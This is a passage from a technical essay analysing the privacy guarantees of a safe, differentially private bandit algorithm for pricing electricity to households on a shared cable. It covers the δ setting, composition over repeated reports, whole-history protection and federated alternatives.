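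The simulation also does not test the regret theorem, because 30,000 rounds are too few to meet its conditions. With an action length of up to 2 and an initial safe ball of radius 1/7, the theorem requires about 322,000 rounds of exploration to cover every direction, and about 25 million to ensure that the shrunken safe region contains a point. Zibaie and colleagues do not state how long their exploration phase lasted, but it must have been much shorter. The curves therefore support the ordering as a rule of thumb for one safe region.

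### A δ of 0.9

The simulation's base setting was ε = 2 and δ = 0.9. The earlier examples used δ = 10⁻⁵, which allows only for rare failures. At δ = 0.9, a meter could send its exact reading 90% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time, and still satisfy the privacy definition, even with ε = 0.

The noise in the simulation does hide more than such a meter would. For a sensitivity of 1, the classical formula gives σ = 0.405. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, the true δ at ε = 2 is then about 0.51. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) propose a measure that is easier to interpret, μ = Δ/σ. It compares the observer's task with telling apart two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. At 6 or more, almost no privacy remains.

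The household with the most noise has μ = 2.5. An observer who knows that its response was at one end of a range of width 1 could guess which end from a single report and be right 89 per cent of the time. In the reversed ordering, household 1 has only a quarter of that noise and μ is 9.9, so the observer would guess wrong less than once in a million reports.

Using δ = 10⁻⁵ in the classical formula would require about six times as much noise, with σ = 2.42. Calibrating by the exact condition would require about five times as much. With six times the noise, the coordinator needs 36 times as many reports for the same accuracy, and the theorem's minimum exploration phase grows from 25 million rounds to about 730 million. It is unclear whether the six orderings would still differ visibly after 30,000 rounds. The simulation shows how to divide noise that provides very little privacy, so it does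 not show how well the algorithm learns when households have meaningful protection.

### One response or a whole history

Even if δ were small, a larger gap in the protection would remain. Zibaie and colleagues prove their privacy guarantee for the response at any single time, but the same household reports in every round, and an observer can combine the reports.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, provide a simple way to add up the loss. Each Gaussian report has a privacy cost of

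ρ = Δ²/(2σ²),

and the costs of separate reports add up. A total cost of ρ guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

for any δ above zero. At the usual σ = 19.4 and Δ = 2, one report costs 0.0053. Over 30,000 rounds the cost is 159.8, and for δ = 10⁻⁵ the total is

ε = 159.8 + 2√(159.8 × 11.5) ≈ 246.

The factor e^ε in the definition is then about 10¹⁰⁷, which rules out practically nothing. (This is already a careful calculation. Simply adding the 30,000 values of ε gives 15,000.)

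Dong and colleagues' measure grows with the square root of the number of reports. The table assumes one report per hour. Its last column applies to an observer who must decide whether every response was −1 or every response was 1, when both were equally likely beforehand.

| Reports | μ | Total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 24 (one day) | 0.51 | 2.6 | 60% |
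| 168 (one week) | 1.3 | 7.3 | 75% |
| 720 (30 days) | 2.8 | 17 | 92% |
| 8,760 (one year) | 9.7 | 93 | over 99.999% |
| 30,000 (3.4 years) | 17.9 | 246 | practically 100% |

By Dong and colleagues' standards, the household's whole history has reasonable protection for about a day and borderline protection after four days. These figures are for the worst case, in which the two histories differ as much as possible in every round. A real household's habits are harder to infer, but the reports still reveal them eventually. After 30,000 reports, the observer can estimate the household's average response with a standard error of 0.11.

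The guarantee for a single response is still useful. If a household was unexpectedly out last Tuesday at 7 p.m., even an observer who knows every other response learns very little about that hour, because only one report depends on it directly. But over the years, the same observer can learn whether the household is usually out on Tuesdays.

### Protecting the whole history

A meter could instead choose its noise so that the full list of 30,000 reports satisfies ε = 0.5. The list can change by a Euclidean distance of up to 2√30,000, so σ has to be √30,000 times as large, or about 3,360. *Improved Matrix Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2021) derives the same square-root growth exactly for repeated Gaussian releases. Older composition theorems required more noise, with variance growing like T log(T/δ) instead of T, according to *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (2020).

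With this much noise the coordinator cannot learn. The average of 30,000 reports has a standard error of 3,360/√30,000 ≈ 19.4, as large as the noise in a single report before. A longer run doesn't help, because the noise in each report grows as fast as averaging reduces it. The regret bound of Safe-Private Lin-UCB grows like (σT)^(2/3) when privacy noise dominates. Replacing σ with σ√T gives σ^(2/3) · T, which grows in proportion to T, as regret does when a coordinator never improves its prices.

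Spreading the noise unevenly over time does not avoid this. For a constant response, the most accurate weighted average of reports with noise levels σₜ has variance 1/Σ(1/σₜ²). With Δ = 2, the total privacy loss is ρ = 2Σ(1/σₜ²), so the standard error is √(2/ρ) whatever the schedule. To estimate one household's response with a standard error of 0.1, the coordinator needs ρ = 200, which means a total ε of about 296.

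*Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Stochastic Aggregative Optimization with Guaranteed Optimality* (2025) proves both accurate convergence and a finite total ε over unlimited rounds, but for a different problem, in which agents exchange intermediate results of a joint optimisation. A finite total requires the privacy loss per round to shrink towards zero. A household's response can reveal as much in the third year as on the first day, so its privacy loss per round shrinks only if the noise grows, and then the later reports add hardly any information.

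A safety limit worsens the conflict for any algorithm that learns from such reports. Suppose a certain high price overloads the cable with one version of household 1, but is safe and the most profitable with a second version. A safe coordinator may ever use that price in at most 5 per cent of runs with the first version. Whole-history privacy at ε = 0.5 allows the probabilities of using it with the two versions to differ by a factor of at most 1.65, so the coordinator can use it in at most about 8 per cent of runs with the second. In the other 92 per cent it never uses the best price, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

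If the aim is only to protect single responses, the household's meter could keep the binary tree itself and send noisy running sums, instead of adding fresh noise each hour. The meter is already trusted with all the true responses, so this would give the saving calculated earlier for a trusted coordinator without anyone having to trust the coordinator. The tree does not help with whole-history protection, because changing the entire history can change a sum of T responses by 2T.

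### When each round brings a new person

*DP-NCB* uses the more common local model for bandits, in which each round involves a different user who perturbs her own reward before reporting it. Each user reports only once, so protecting one response protects everything she contributes. After 30,000 rounds, every user still has a guarantee of ε = 0.5, and the coordinator's average has the same standard error of 0.11 as before. That average now estimates the reward for people in general and reveals little about any one of them.

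The arrangement works only if people share something the learner can estimate. The ten households do not, because each has its own θₘ. If 1,000 households reacted to prices in the same way, they could split the 30,000 reports into 30 each, and each household's total ε would be about 2.9 instead of 246. The total for anyone who returns must still cover all their visits. *Support-Constrained Local Randomizers for Robust Private Distribution Learning* (2026) likewise notes that repeated participation requires composition.

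Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Linear Contextual Bandits with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied how much a shared parameter can help when the same people take part in the whole run. In their setting, M clients have the same unknown parameter θ. Each client uses its raw data to choose its own actions and exchanges information with a server. The actions have no safety constraints.

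The usual confidence-bound methods fail because they send the matrix of past actions to the server, and one client's whole history can change that matrix by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T. Noise large enough to hide such a change leads to regret proportional to T. The paper's algorithm, ROBIN, combines the clients' estimates of θ without using these matrices. It requires contexts varied enough that even the best policy's actions cover every direction, and a condition on how clearly the best action beats the others. With a trusted server, its regret grows only with powers of log T. Once M exceeds about 1/ε², whole-history privacy no longer raises the paper's lower bounds.

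Huang and colleagues proved that, without a trusted server, whole-history privacy multiplies the regret by at least 1/√ε or 1/ε, depending on the assumptions, as long as ε is at least about 1/M. For smaller ε, sharing is hardly worthwhile, and their lower bounds suggest that each client should learn only from its own data.

Households on a shared cable could learn alone only if the coordinator gave each a fixed share of the limit. Each meter could then run a safe learner on its true responses, and no report would need to leave the house. But household 1 could never use capacity that household 2 leaves free, so the coordinator would lose reward whenever the best division of the limit differs from the fixed one.
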